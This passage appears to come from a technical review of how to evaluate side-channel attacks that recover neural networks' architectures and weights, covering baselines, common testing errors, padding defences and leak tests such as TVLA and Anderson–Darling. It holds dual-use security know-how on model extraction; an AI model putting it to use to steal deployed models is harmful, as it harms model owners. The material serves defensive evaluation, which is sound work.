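An attack can reduce the number of candidate structures by a larger factor and still leave more of them. Yan and colleagues used Prime+Probe against Intel's MKL to cut the candidates for ResNet-50 from 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> to 5.7 × 10<sup>15</sup>, a factor of about 10<sup>31</sup>, but that is still far too many to train. The number of remaining candidates is more useful than the reduction factor, provided that the true structure is among them. Both versions of the paper consider only multiples of 64 filters, so neither the initial nor the final set would include a network with 33 filters in a layer.

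The layer errors that Hong and colleagues report can also understate the error of a single recording, because they come from counts averaged over ten queries. If a network has 16 convolutional layers and an attacker counts 15 in one run and 17 in the next, the average is correct even though both recordings are wrong. Counts also ignore order, so recovering two layers in the wrong order adds no error.

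An attack's accuracy at identifying a model from a list needs the right baseline. *F-BLEAU* compares an attacker with someone who can't observe the system but knows how common each secret is and always guesses the most common one. If 60% of companies in an industry ran ResNet-50, this person would be right 60% of the time. An attack with 65% accuracy would then add little, even though 65% is more than eight times the 7.7% expected from guessing among 13 equally common models.

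The number of bits recovered per weight is hard to interpret without the number format. Several papers covered in *SoK*, a review of physical attacks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), recover 8 bits per weight, which is all of an 8-bit integer but only a quarter of a 32-bit number. Guessing gets about half of all bits right if zeros and ones are equally common, so "50% of bits correct" can mean that nothing leaked. An average over the whole network also hides how errors in one layer spread to the recovery of later layers, which Horváth and colleagues found in simulations.

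A substitute's accuracy doesn't measure how closely it copies the original. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images might make exactly the same mistakes and agree every time. If they never make a mistake on the same image, they agree on only 80%.

### Common errors

Testing on an idle machine can mislead in either direction. Cache attacks usually look stronger there because no other program disturbs them. The host-memory attack by Song and colleagues looks weaker because it needs a busy memory system. On an idle server, it detected none of 30 periods of activity, but detected all 30 once the attacker created some load. The operator should test with normal traffic and with any extra load that a neighbour could generate.

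If the same runs appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by memorizing them. Splitting one recording between the two sets causes a similar but less obvious problem, because conditions drift over time and neighbouring pieces resemble each other. In one test, Song and colleagues set their detector on the first ten requests and scored 0.885 on the last ten. When they mixed early and late data in both sets, the score rose to 0.956. Their baseline could drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds in a minute, more than the size of the signal. If an operator records every ResNet-50 run in the morning and every VGG-16 run in the afternoon, the classifier may learn to distinguish the time of day instead of the network.

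Leaving out failed recordings also makes the attack look more effective than it is. The operator should decide in advance what counts as a usable recording and report how many were unusable.

A protection can look strong because the attacker hasn't adapted to it, as in the decoy test by Hong and colleagues. Song and colleagues ran a better test on a protection that makes the victim access a constant amount of memory. They retrained the attacker on recordings made with the protection on, then tested the attacker on separate recordings.

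| Memory the victim keeps touching | Retrained attacker's score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| No padding | 0.96 |
| 64 MB | 0.70 |
| 256 MB | 0.47 |

The smaller setting still leaked clearly. At 256 MB, the attacker did no better than in a control with nothing to distinguish, where it scored 0.49. The 95% range for the protected score was 0.35 to 0.56, so a weak leak could remain.

The last common error is to ignore models outside the list, which an ordinary classifier will label as one of the listed models. The operator can test for this by training the classifier on 12 of the 13 models, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each model. The classifier should have a "none of these" output, and the operator should measure how often it uses that output correctly and how often it wrongly rejects a model it was trained on.

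### Tests borrowed from cryptography

Engineers who check encryption hardware often use Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which looks for a difference between two sets of recordings without attempting an attack. One set might come from a fixed input and the other from random inputs. At each moment in the recordings, the test compares the two averages:

*t* = (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>1</sub>²/*n* + *s*<sub>2</sub>²/*n*)

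Here *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the averages, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> measure the spread in each set, and *n* is the number of recordings per set. By convention, a *t* above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Noise alone produces such a value about seven times in a million. The threshold is strict because a recording can contain many moments. With 100,000 of them, an ordinary 5% threshold would give about 5,000 false alarms, while this one gives fewer than one on average.

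To check whether a co-located classifier leaks its weights, an operator can compare side-channel measurements from two sets of weights in the same structure, such as the two that PyTorch publishes for ResNet-50, run on the same inputs. A difference that persists after many restarts in random order suggests that the channel carries information about the weights. Comparing two different structures, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, is less useful. They take different amounts of time to run, so the test will almost certainly find a difference, but that difference doesn't show whether an attacker could rebuild either one.

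A low *t* is weak evidence of safety because *t* grows with the number of recordings. Suppose that the average timings for two sets of weights differ by 1 nanosecond and that individual readings have a standard deviation of 50 nanoseconds. The system passes with 10,000 recordings per set, where *t* is about 1.4, but fails with 200,000, where *t* is about 6.3.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (*No TPU Left Behind*, 2025) protect a Google Edge TPU, a small accelerator, by training several versions of each layer's weights and picking one at random on every run. This brought *t* below the threshold of 4.5 for most of a network. The protection increases the spread but leaves the averages unchanged, so by the formula, an attacker with enough extra recordings would bring *t* back above the threshold. Kurian and colleagues tested against physical measurements and excluded attacks through shared processor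 hardware, so their scores don't carry over to a cache attack.

TVLA also misses leaks that don't change the average. If one model causes reads of 40 and 200 cycles equally often and another always causes reads of 120, the averages are identical, but the individual reads differ enough to tell the models apart. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) instead uses the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution. On a small network in an embedded device, the test found leaks that TVLA missed, even though the device shuffled the order of its calculations. The paper also describes training a neural network to tell the two sets of recordings apart. The network can use patterns spread over many moments and can handle recordings that don't line up in time, as often happens when a spying program doesn't control when the victim starts.

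Finding a difference doesn't prove that an attacker can use it. Mikulec and colleagues therefore followed their test with an attack on the moments it had flagged, and recovered the part of one weight that sets its approximate size. An operator whose model fails a statistical test needs to try a similar attack to learn what an attacker could recover.
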